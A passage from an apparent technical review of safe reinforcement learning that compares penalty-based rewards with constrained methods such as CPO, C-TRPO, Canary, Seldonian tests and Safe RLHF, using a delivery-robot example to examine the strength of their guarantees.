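The formulas behind Safe Policy Gradient imply that choosing an enormous penalty to avoid these calculations would make guaranteed learning much slower. The smoothness constant L, which sets the method's step size, is proportional to the largest reward magnitude R, so raising R from 1 to 50 makes the step 50 times smaller. With w = 50, a collision in the lobby gives the robot a reward of 2 − 50 = −48, so R has to be about 48.

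The batch size is 4ε(δ)²/‖g‖², where g is the estimated gradient and ε(δ) sets the margin for its error. The gradient estimators are linear in the rewards, so a worst-case error margin should also grow in proportion to R. If the gradient keeps its length, the batch then grows by a factor of up to 50², or 2,500. At that factor, the first update in the control task discussed earlier would need more than 110 million trials instead of 45,000. The guaranteed gain per trial, ‖g‖⁴/(32Lε(δ)²), would fall by a factor of up to 125,000. These factors are inferred from the formulas, not measured. The batch may grow less if the error margin depends on how much the observed returns vary.

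A collision penalty reduces the guaranteed gain because it raises the largest possible reward magnitude even when the agent is learning something harmless, such as which of two empty corridors is faster. Multiplying all rewards by 50 would not have this effect, because the gradient would grow by the same factor. The bounds that use exact advantages have the same weakness. If the largest advantage becomes 50 times bigger while the surrogate gain from a harmless change stays the same, the best step and the guaranteed gain both become 50 times smaller.

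A larger penalty does not make up for scarce data either. If the robot happens not to collide with anything on its trial trips through the lobby, the size of the penalty does not affect the estimate.

### Penalties that make the best policy safe

Several papers derive sufficient penalties for tasks with many steps. Most of their results concern the optimal policy, which the agent reaches at the end of training, if at all. These results do not directly cover the policies the agent follows during training.

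Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study vehicles and aircraft that switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. The agent decides at each step which controller to use. Their method keeps the original reward in safe states and replaces it in unsafe states with

−r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of states and r_max is the largest original reward. The theorem assumes that the original rewards are never negative and that every action has a single, certain outcome. If a safe policy exists, the optimal policy under the new reward is then also the best safe policy under the original one.

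The proof compares the largest possible gain with the smallest possible loss. A deterministic policy that ever reaches an unsafe state must do so before step n. Otherwise it would return to an earlier state first and repeat the same safe loop forever. The discounted penalty is therefore more than γⁿ times the full penalty, so the loss still exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any run can earn. Every unsafe deterministic policy thus has a negative return, and every safe one has a return of at least zero.

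This argument proves more than the theorem claims. It shows that, among deterministic policies, a safe starting policy has a higher return than every unsafe policy, which is the premise that monotonic improvement needs. But the methods with improvement guarantees mostly use random policies. Suppose γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and n = 100, which makes the penalty about 376,000, and suppose the starting policy has a return of 5. A random policy could earn close to 10 but enter an unsafe state once in every 100,000 runs. The penalty lowers its return by at most 3.8 on average, so its return is still higher than the starting policy's. Miller and colleagues count a policy as safe only if it has no chance of reaching an unsafe state, so by their definition the new policy is unsafe. The formula for w avoids this problem by allowing a small amount of expected harm.

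The penalty also grows exponentially with the number of states. With 1,000 states instead of 100, it would be about 6 × 10⁴⁶, too large for the 32-bit numbers common in neural-network training. If actions have random outcomes, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. When the rarest outcome of an action has a probability of 0.1, this can multiply the penalty by 10ⁿ.

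In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states in the penalty formula with the episode length. For 400 steps and γ = 0.995, with a reward of 1 per step, the formula gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500. The resulting agents stayed safe in all the tested scenarios, including some with starting conditions they had not met in training. However, Miller and colleagues trained them in simulation with PPO, evaluated the policy after each of 20 training rounds and picked the best performer among the safe ones. An agent learning on a real aircraft could not discard its unsafe policies this way, because the aircraft would already have flown under them.

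Knowledge of how soon harm must occur can make the penalty much smaller. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, restate a condition from earlier work on irrecoverable states, from which no sequence of actions can avoid harm. A car that is too close to a wall to brake is in such a state. If harm always follows within H steps, and the agent receives −c at every step from then on, a sufficient penalty is

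c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_min is the smallest reward. This makes the best run that ends in harm worse than the worst run that stays safe. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c must exceed about 1.2 for H = 10 and 4.5 for H = 100. These figures look small beside 1,500 partly because the penalty repeats at every step. Its discounted total is 100 times larger.

Honari and colleagues also rescale the rewards with a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of future harm. A higher estimate shrinks positive rewards and magnifies negative ones. They prove that every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one if the rescaling strength meets a certain condition. With c as large as above, even a rescaling strength close to zero meets this condition, so the condition mainly keeps the rescaling from undoing the effect of the penalty. The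 proof assumes bounded rewards and no randomness in whether a state is harmful. They present the guarantee as applying to the converged policy.

The algorithm estimates the range of rewards during training and updates the penalty and the rescaling to match. This breaks the induction behind monotonic improvement, because the reward changes between updates. One update may improve the return under the old reward and the next may improve it under the new reward, but that doesn't guarantee that the latest policy is better than the first under either reward.

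### Safety terms that depend on the policy

Some methods define the safety part of the reward in terms of the agent's own future behaviour. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) multiplies each reward by the probability that the run stays safe after the action. This is meant to cancel rewards earned through unsafe behaviour, but it usually only reduces them. If a single collision makes a run unsafe, the robot still prefers the express route, which scores 5 × 0.85 = 4.25, compared with 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the lobby and 1 for the corridor.

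Mhamed and Gu give an example of this themselves. One action leads to a violation half the time, but its reward is so large that its advantage is still +40 after scaling, compared with −40 for the safe action, so an update would make the unsafe action more likely. They suggest raising the probability of staying safe to a power k before multiplying. For the robot, k = 7 is enough to make the lobby worse than the corridor, but the express route requires k = 10. As with an additive penalty, the right strength depends on the most tempting unsafe option. As k grows without bound, only actions certain to stay safe keep their rewards.

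Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee for every update in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They train simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary between runs. Their training objective adds α times a safety score to the value of each action. The score ranges from −1 to 0 and is closer to 0 when actions near the chosen one account for less of the policy's expected future cost.

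Write J_R for the ordinary return, J_safe for the average safety score and Δ for the change that an update causes. Kwon and colleagues apply TRPO's improvement bound to J_R + αJ_safe. If an update does not lower this sum, then ΔJ_R + αΔJ_safe ≥ 0, which gives two limits:

- When safety improves, ΔJ_R ≥ −αΔJ_safe, so the return falls by at most α times the gain in safety.
- When the return improves, ΔJ_safe ≥ −ΔJ_R/α, so safety falls by at most 1/α times the gain in return.

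The second limit has the same form as the limit on harm derived above, with α in place of w. With α = 0.5, a gain of 0.1 in return can offset a drop of 0.2 in the safety score. The guarantee therefore limits how far the safety score can fall for a given gain in return, but still allows it to fall. To keep the score above a fixed minimum throughout training, α would have to be large enough that even the largest possible gain in return could not offset a drop below that minimum, just as w must be.

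There are stronger reasons to doubt the result. TRPO's proof requires a fixed reward for each step so that the value of one state cancels against the value of the next. The safety score lacks this structure and changes with the policy. Kwon and colleagues say their analysis follows directly from the original proofs, but they give no new proof that accounts for this difference.

The score also measures the share of the expected cost that comes from certain actions, not the size of the cost. In a version of the score for the two-route robot, the policy "always lobby" gets −1 whether 10% or 50% of its trips end in a collision, because all the expected cost comes from the lobby either way. So an update could make the robot much more dangerous without lowering its safety score.

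Kwon and colleagues also derive a limit on how much one update can raise the expected cost, and conclude that a larger α tightens it. They replace the largest cost advantage in an existing bound with a constant plus a term that shrinks as α grows. But that constant is already at least as large as any possible cost advantage, with or without the safety term, so the new limit is never tighter than the existing one. With costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the constant alone allows the expected cost to rise by about 140,000, although the expected cost can never exceed 100.

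A third result compares only policies that never incur any cost. Their safety score is always zero, so the augmented objective ranks them in the same order as the ordinary return. The result does not show that an unsafe policy must score lower than a safe one, which the premise requires.

The experiments are consistent with this reading. On a task where a robot follows a circular path, 2.47% of steps had a violation without the safety term, compared with 0.98% with α = 0.1 and 1.55% with α = 1. On a button-pressing task, the share was 1.69% without the term and 1.77% with α = 1. Each result averages only three training runs, so some of these differences may be noise, but a larger α did not reliably reduce violations.

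Kwon and colleagues combine a safety term in the objective with a shield. When the robot acts, the shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions and discards those that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. The combination gave a better balance of return and violations than either alone. The shield works with any reward, but it requires accurate predictions and at least one safe candidate action.

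### Rewards built from written requirements

Setting one penalty is difficult, and real applications can have many requirements. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that self-driving cars may have to satisfy more than 200. Their method sorts a formal list of requirements into safety, target and comfort classes and automatically builds the reward from it. In their main example, a cart must carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle to a target. The safety requirements are that the pole never falls or hits the obstacle and that the cart stays on its track. The target requirement is to arrive in time, and the comfort requirement is to keep the pole nearly vertical. The cart has to tilt the pole to pass under the obstacle, so it must sometimes violate the comfort requirement.

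Berducci and Grosu put only the target and comfort requirements into the reward. The basic reward is 1 whenever the cart is at the target and 0 otherwise, which gives the agent little guidance at first. They therefore add

γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. The potential Ψ is higher in states that come closer to meeting the requirements. It multiplies the comfort scores by the target score, so comfort counts for more as the cart approaches the target.

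This technique, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the potential is zero at the end of a run, the discounted extra rewards sum to −Ψ(s₀), because each potential after the first cancels. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Potential-based shaping leaves every difference in return J(π′) − J(π) unchanged, so a reward encodes danger after shaping exactly when it did before. Shaping can help an agent learn faster without raising the relative return of unsafe policies, but a collision penalty has to lower their return relative to the starting policy.

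Berducci and Grosu handle safety through separate costs, one for each safety requirement. Before the agent adopts a new policy, their algorithm uses importance sampling on stored trials to calculate an upper bound on each of the policy's expected costs. It accepts the policy only if every bound is at or below a threshold, such as the estimated cost of the current policy. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an update raises none of the expected costs. This guarantee applies to every update, not just to the optimal policy, and it doesn't require the reward to encode safety. If the first policy's costs are within their safety limits and no update raises them, later policies are also within those limits, however the reward ranks them.

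The proof has gaps like those in some of the earlier tests of return. It assumes that the estimated costs are normally distributed and that the estimated cost of the current policy is exact. The algorithm may also test many candidates on the same data until one passes, but the stated failure probability covers only one test.

In a simpler cart-pole task, Berducci and Grosu compared their algorithm with an ordinary policy-gradient method over five runs. At a well-chosen learning rate, both methods reduced the expected cost, and the ordinary method learned faster. At ten times that rate, the ordinary method's costs swung widely, while their algorithm's tested updates lowered the cost steadily apart from small fluctuations. The experiment shows that testing costs directly can prevent setbacks, but the agent was not safe from the beginning because it started with a random, unsafe policy.

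## Safety as a separate constraint

Berducci and Grosu left safety out of the reward and checked each cost directly before every update. A larger family of methods gives each cost a fixed limit and searches for the highest return within those limits. With these methods, the designers of the delivery robot would specify only their limit of 0.02 collisions per delivery. They would no longer have to find a penalty w large enough to outweigh every possible benefit of a dangerous policy.

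### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for this approach, the constrained Markov decision process, adds cost functions and limits to an ordinary Markov decision process. Every step produces a cost as well as a reward. The expected cost of a policy, C(π), is the expected discounted sum of its costs, and the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

with one such condition for each cost if there are several. A policy that meets every limit is feasible.

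In the robot example, the return is now just the average delivery value, 1 + p, and the expected cost is the collision rate, 0.1p. Every p up to 0.2 is feasible, so the best feasible policy takes the lobby on one delivery in five and earns 1.2. This policy has to be random, because always taking the corridor earns only 1 and always taking the lobby breaks the limit. Without a constraint, a problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

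If the designers also know the transition probabilities, they can compute the best feasible policy exactly. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) explains that this turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem with reliable solution methods. Learning algorithms are for problems that are too large to solve this way or whose transition probabilities are unknown.

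When safety is a separate constraint, the safety argument no longer depends on the reward. If the first policy is feasible, every update produces another feasible policy, and every feasible policy is safe, then every policy during training is safe, even if the return falls along the way. The monotonic-improvement guarantee is then needed only to protect the agent's performance.

### Bounding return and cost together

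The improvement bound applies to costs as well as rewards, because its derivation works for any bounded quantity that adds up over steps. Achiam and colleagues used this in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They apply the bound once from below, to the return, and once from above, to the cost:

C(π′) − C(π) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C·D̄/(1 − γ)²

Here L_C is the surrogate computed from cost advantages, ε_C is the largest absolute average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, and D̄ is the average distance between the policies. The algorithm adds the penalty this time to guard against the surrogate underestimating the cost.

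The two-ramp example shows why the penalty is necessary. Each burnt-out motor counts as a cost of 1. As before, the old policy always climbs slowly, and the new one climbs each ramp fast with probability α. The old policy's data contain no hot motor, so the surrogate predicts no rise in cost, but the new policy burns out the motor with probability α². The coin-toss argument bounds the surrogate's error by 2α². With a cost limit of 0.02, an algorithm that respects this bound stops at α = 0.1, where the true probability of a burnout is 0.01.

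CPO's ideal update maximises the return surrogate minus the return penalty over policies for which the old cost, the cost surrogate and the cost penalty add up to no more than the limit d. If the old policy is feasible, it is one of these policies, so the update never lowers the return, for the same reason as in the unconstrained case. The update also keeps the cost within the limit, so if the first policy is feasible, every later policy is too.

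Achiam and colleagues write both penalties as a coefficient times the square root of the average KL divergence. The coefficients have to shrink as the new policy approaches the old one, as ε and ε_C do. If they were constants that covered every possible policy, then with γ at 0.5 or more, the penalty on the return would always cancel the surrogate gain, as in the bound of Sun and colleagues.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, avoid this difficulty by using the largest KL divergence in any state, without a square root. They study several agents that share a reward but have separate costs. Two cars that each drive safely alone may still collide at a junction if neither takes the other into account. In their algorithm, the agents update in turn, each allowing for the new policies of those before it. The cost bound adds up the divergences of all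 the agents, since a change in one agent's policy can bring the others into unfamiliar states. Gu and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm never lowers the return and satisfies every constraint at every iteration. They concede that computing the largest divergence over all states can be intractable in practice.

### The practical version of CPO

Achiam and colleagues expected the ideal update to take very small steps when γ is close to 1. The version they trained replaces both penalties with a cap on the average KL divergence, as TRPO does; this section writes the cap as δ. Each update maximises the return surrogate while keeping the old policy's cost plus the cost surrogate at or below d.

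This update can lower the return and break the limit. The paper's two propositions limit only how far. If the old policy is feasible, one update lowers the return by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², and the new policy's cost satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible breach is about 1,400 times ε_C. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous unless ε_C is below about 0.07. This means the new policy's choices must not raise the expected future cost by more than about 0.07 on average in any state. If ε_C were 1, reducing the possible breach to 1 would require lowering δ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is about two million times smaller.

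CPO's implementation makes the same approximations as TRPO's, and its line search also shortens any step that breaks the estimated cost constraint. If a bad step has made the policy so unsafe that no update within the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost regardless of the reward. This step can lower the return by more than the first proposition allows.

Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin. They added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and constrained this larger cost. The added term raises the cost before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and it makes rare costs easier to learn from.

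The CPO experiments used simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one kind of task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO brought the constrained cost close to its limit in every task and mostly held it there. It came close to satisfying the true constraint without the inflated cost, and did better with it. The reported curves are averages over five or ten training runs, so they do not show that every policy in every run satisfied the constraint.

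### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

CPO's constraint has no effect until an update would cross the limit, so the policy can move directly toward the limit, and an error in the estimated cost can push it over. Milosevic and colleagues designed C-TRPO to slow the policy before it reaches the limit. They add a barrier to the KL divergence, so the measured distance between two policies also depends on how much of the remaining safety margin the update uses. The trust region contains the policies whose total distance from the old policy is at most δ.

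One of the barriers they propose is logarithmic. If the old policy's cost is m below the limit and the new policy's cost is m′ below it, the barrier adds

β·[log(m′/m) + m/m′ − 1]

to the distance, where β sets its strength. With β = 1, halving the margin adds 0.31, using up 90% of it adds 6.7, and using up 99% adds 94. A policy on or beyond the limit is infinitely far away, so every trust region contains only safe policies. With a cap of 0.01, no update can use more than about 13% of the remaining margin. The delivery robot could approach p = 0.2 in ever smaller steps but never pass it.

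An algorithm cannot compute this update exactly, because the barrier depends on the expected cost of the new policy, which has not yet run. C-TRPO therefore substitutes the cost surrogate, as CPO does, and estimates it from samples. The surrogate can miss costs that arise in states outside the data, and sampling errors can make an unsafe policy look safe. The bound on the worst-case breach has the same form as CPO's, except that the barrier uses part of the cap δ and leaves less for the KL divergence. If the barrier's share is small, the bound is almost as loose as CPO's.

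The tested version also has a weaker barrier, based on x log x, which Milosevic and colleagues chose because it performed better than the logarithmic one. In the surrogate form, this barrier adds only β times the old margin at the limit, instead of growing without bound. When the margin is small enough, one update can reach the estimated limit but not exceed it.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that training stays in the safe set and converges to the best safe policy if it follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps and the policy class can represent every policy. Real training takes finite steps along estimated gradients and can leave the safe set, so C-TRPO needs a recovery step like CPO's. Once the policy becomes unsafe, the algorithm minimises the cost until it falls to 80% of the limit.

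The experiments compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The main safety measure was cost regret, the total amount by which the expected cost exceeded the limit over all training iterations. A method that never exceeded the limit would score zero.

| Task | C-TRPO return | CPO return | C-TRPO cost regret | CPO cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
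| Ant velocity | 3,099 | 3,107 | 244 | 1,324 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 2,834 | 2,824 | 105 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,513 | 5,570 | 186 | 117 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,669 | 1,696 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
| Racecar circle | 30.3 | 29.8 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| Point goal | 20.9 | 20.4 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
| Point push | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2,626 | 2,701 |
| Car button | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6,300 | 6,067 |

C-TRPO had lower regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, with similar returns. It reduced regret by 91% on the half-cheetah task but only 3% on the point-goal and point-push tasks, and 3% is well within the variation between runs. C-TRPO without its stricter recovery rule still had lower regret than CPO with that rule, so the rule does not explain all of the improvement. Neither method reached zero regret on any task, so both used unsafe policies during training.

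Later work has moved away from keeping every policy safe. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises C-TRPO for learning slowly from its data and for needing a recovery step, because its update is undefined outside the safe set. It replaces the barrier with a penalty in PPO's objective, so policies can be unsafe during training. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO's updates near the limit as conservative but stable.

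### Single steps and bad runs

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. Suppose the robot works in shifts of 100 deliveries. Two collisions in every shift give the same average as 100 collisions in one shift out of fifty, but most designers would consider the second pattern much worse.

In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) want the limit to hold at every step. Treating each step as a separate constraint would be too slow, so they constrain the highest cost in a run. The algorithm adds the highest cost so far to the state. When a step exceeds that value, it incurs a new cost equal to the excess, and these increments add up to the highest cost of the run. Because the highest cost is now expressed as a sum over steps, a version of CPO's bound applies to it.

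The guarantee still concerns an average, the expected value of the highest cost. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, this expected value is the probability that a run contains at least one collision. A limit of 0.02 would permit a collision in one run out of fifty. Zhao and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee hard limits at every step during training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. An agent that doesn't know what an action does may have to try it to find out.

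Their bound also grows quickly with the length of a run. For runs of H + 1 steps, the penalty contains a factor of 2(H + 1). Their conversion from total variation distance to KL divergence also appears to omit a factor of √(H + 1), which is about 32 for runs of 1,000 steps. The usual conversion applies to averages over states, but their formula sums the distances over all the steps of a run.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of a bad run. Their method, Canary, first appeared in January 2026. It aims to keep the probability that a run's total cost exceeds ℓ at or below a small threshold q. Counting the runs that exceed ℓ gives a poor estimate when such runs are rare, since a batch of trials may contain none. Canary instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution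 with a finite variance, implies that the probability is at most q if μ is no greater than ℓ and

(1/q − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For q = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

The requirement from Cantelli's inequality is strict. Suppose collisions are independent and the designers allow more than five in at most 2% of the robot's 100-delivery shifts. With p = 0.2, the number of collisions has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and it exceeds five in about 1.6% of shifts. The policy is therefore acceptable, but the inequality would certify it only if the limit were at least about 11.8. With a limit of five, it certifies only policies with p up to about 0.04, which gives up most of the benefit of using the lobby.

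A less cautious method that assumes total costs follow a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the probability of a bad run. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would have understated it by a factor of about two million.

Canary was tested on three simulated tasks, with q = 0.02 and 30 runs per method. The table compares it with CPO, adapted to constrain the frequency of bad runs, and with CVaR-CPO, which constrains the average cost of the worst 2% of runs. The safety figures cover the second half of training.

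| Task | Method | Probability of a bad run | Share of training runs within the threshold | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation around hazards | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
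| | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest probability of a bad run on every task, and also the lowest return of the three methods. On the first two tasks, every training run ended with a slight violation of the algorithm's own constraint, the Cantelli condition. The policies were still mostly safe on those tasks because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative.

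Canary has a worst-case bound similar to CPO's, with the same factor of √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)². Tangri and Calliess state that no update is guaranteed to keep bad runs within the limit. The experiments did not discount costs, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite, which means the theorem does not explain the measured safety. The estimates are also stable only if the share of runs with any cost is larger than q. Canary's advantage over counting bad runs comes from the runs that incur some cost but stay within ℓ, so it would disappear if nearly every run with a cost were bad.

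### Constraints compared with weighted penalties

The simplest alternative to a constraint is to subtract w times the cost from the reward. For the delivery robot, no fixed w singles out the best feasible policy, p = 0.2. Any w below 10 leads to p = 1, which breaks the limit, and any w above 10 leads to p = 0, which is safe but earns 1 instead of 1.2. At exactly 10, every p has the same penalized return.

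A constraint also needs less revision when the building changes. If the express route opens, the limit stays at 0.02, and the best feasible policy takes that route on about 13% of deliveries and earns 1.53. A designer using a penalty would have to notice the new route and raise w from just above 10 to above 26.7, or the robot would take the express route every time.

The robot's problem may seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a suitable set of weights reproduces the best constrained return exactly. To see how this works for the robot, subtract w only for collisions above the limit:

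1 + p − w(0.1p − 0.02)

The highest value over all p is 1.6 for w = 5, 1.2 for w = 10 and 1.4 for w = 20. Over all possible weights, the smallest such maximum is 1.2. The best feasible policy also has a return of 1.2, so the duality gap, the difference between the two, is zero. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy strictly inside the limits, such as always taking the corridor. With neural networks, a gap can remain, but it is small if the network can represent policies accurately.

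The theorem concerns the value of the best return, but the robot has to run a policy that achieves it. At w = 10, every policy from p = 0.2 to the unsafe p = 1 maximises the weighted reward. An algorithm that finds the correct weight and maximises the weighted reward may therefore still return an unsafe policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. Their solution is to keep changing the weight during operation and to include it in the state that the agent observes. After each delivery, the robot would raise w if it had collided with someone and lower it slightly if it had not:

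w ← max(0, w + η·(collision − 0.02))

"Collision" is 1 if a delivery has a collision and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The robot takes the lobby when w is below 10 and the corridor when w is above 10. A lobby trip raises w by 0.08η on average, and a corridor trip lowers it by 0.02η. In the long run, these changes balance when the robot makes four corridor trips for every lobby trip, so p = 0.2. A single collision raises w by 0.98η, and the robot needs 49 deliveries without a collision to bring it back down.

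This method achieves the best constrained behaviour as a long-run average by alternating between a policy with no collisions and one with five times the permitted collision rate. The average doesn't limit how many collisions can occur in a particular week, and the robot must be able to detect its collisions while in service.

Many algorithms adjust the weight similarly during training, using the estimated cost of each policy. The weight lags behind the policy, so in theory only the final policy has to meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues compared this approach with CPO, which computes new weights from scratch for each update. On the ant's circle task, the learned weight seemed adequate until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose sharply before the weight had adjusted. Starting from a very high weight of 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could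 substantially lower its return.

Fixed weights were also hard to choose. On the same ant task, a weight of 1 produced a robot that incurred very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. In the later comparison by Milosevic and colleagues, a version of TRPO with a learned weight had a cost regret of 2,774 on the ant velocity task, compared with 1,324 for CPO and 244 for C-TRPO. The TRPO version's final policy was within the limit on average, so comparing only final policies would have hidden most of its breaches during training.

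### Constraints that users write

The people who know which behaviour is harmful are often not the people who design the algorithm. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed that designers build "Seldonian" algorithms, which let users state their own safety constraints. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that positive values are unacceptable, and the maximum probability with which the algorithm may return a solution with g above zero.

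The procedure resembles high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas developed earlier with other colleagues, but it tests a user-defined function g instead of the return. The algorithm accepts a candidate only if an upper confidence limit on g is zero or lower.

One demonstration used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule that sets each patient's insulin dose, and the constraint required that low blood sugar not become more common than under the initial rule. A doctor can state this requirement without deciding how many hours of high blood sugar are as bad as one hour of low blood sugar, a choice that a weighted reward would require.

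The guarantee depends on g. If a doctor defines g by counting episodes of low blood sugar but not their severity, a new rule can pass the test with fewer but more dangerous episodes. The confidence limit accounts for the limited number of patients in the data, but more data would not correct the definition.

### Costs learned from human judgements

Nobody can write a formula that measures the harm in an arbitrary piece of text, so developers of language models train a second model to estimate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people judge helpfulness and harm together, the single score implicitly determines how much extra helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm.

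In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, whose score is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The language model was then trained to maximise expected reward, while a learned weight on the cost kept the expected cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses in the paper's evaluation fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

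This was a large improvement, but the method offers no guarantee for intermediate policies, because it adjusts the weight during training. Its constraint also averages over prompts, so very harmless answers to easy questions can offset a dangerous answer to another question. If three responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.25, and the model meets a limit of zero even though a quarter of its responses are harmful.

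Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Guarantees*, combine the learned cost with a Seldonian test. They first train the language model under a pessimistic version of the constraint, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the test. They then use separate data to compute an upper confidence limit on the model's expected cost, and they reject the model if this limit is too high. The probability of accepting a model that breaks the constraint is at most a threshold the user sets. They apply the method to three language models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

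The test accounts for the error that comes from evaluating a limited number of responses, but not for errors in the cost model that scores them. If the annotators failed to recognise a plausible but dangerous medical recommendation, the cost model may learn to give such advice a negative cost. A language model that often gives this advice could then pass the test with high statistical confidence. The expected cost can also be higher for users who ask different questions from those in the test.

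### The premise about the cost

A separate constraint removes one difficult requirement. Designers no longer have to ensure that every unsafe policy scores less than the first policy once the benefits and the penalties have been added up. They now need a different premise:

every policy with C(π) ≤ d is safe

A cost function is usually easier to examine than a reward, because it only has to measure harm, not weigh it against everything else. But constraint algorithms cannot establish that the cost function measures harm correctly, just as a monotonic-improvement algorithm cannot establish that its reward encodes danger. The proofs of Achiam and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Milosevic and colleagues hold for any bounded cost function, including one that counts the wrong events.

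A constraint can tolerate less measurement error than a large penalty. Suppose the robot's bumper registers only half of its collisions. The recorded collision rate is then 0.05p, and the best policy under the limit of 0.02 appears to be p = 0.4. Its true collision rate is 0.04, twice what the designers permit. With a penalty of 50 per recorded collision, a trip through the lobby would still earn only 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.5, and the robot would stay in the corridor. The penalty makes the robot forgo lobby trips that the limit would allow, and this margin absorbs the measurement error. A successful constraint algorithm uses the whole allowance, so any harm that the cost misses pushes the true total over the limit.

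## Which safety requirements one reward can express

Penalties and constraints both assume that designers can express harm as a number for each step. For some safety requirements, no reward of the usual kind ranks policies correctly. The safety argument depends on only part of that ranking, so this limitation weakens it less than it might seem.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004 (Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*, suggesting that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. They argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and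 attitudes to risk, and that a method that solves this general problem also solves its special cases (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Scalar reward is not enough*).

The best support for the hypothesis comes from decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem starts from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
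- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility u. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. They set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises u:

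reward for a step = u(history after the step) − u(history before it)

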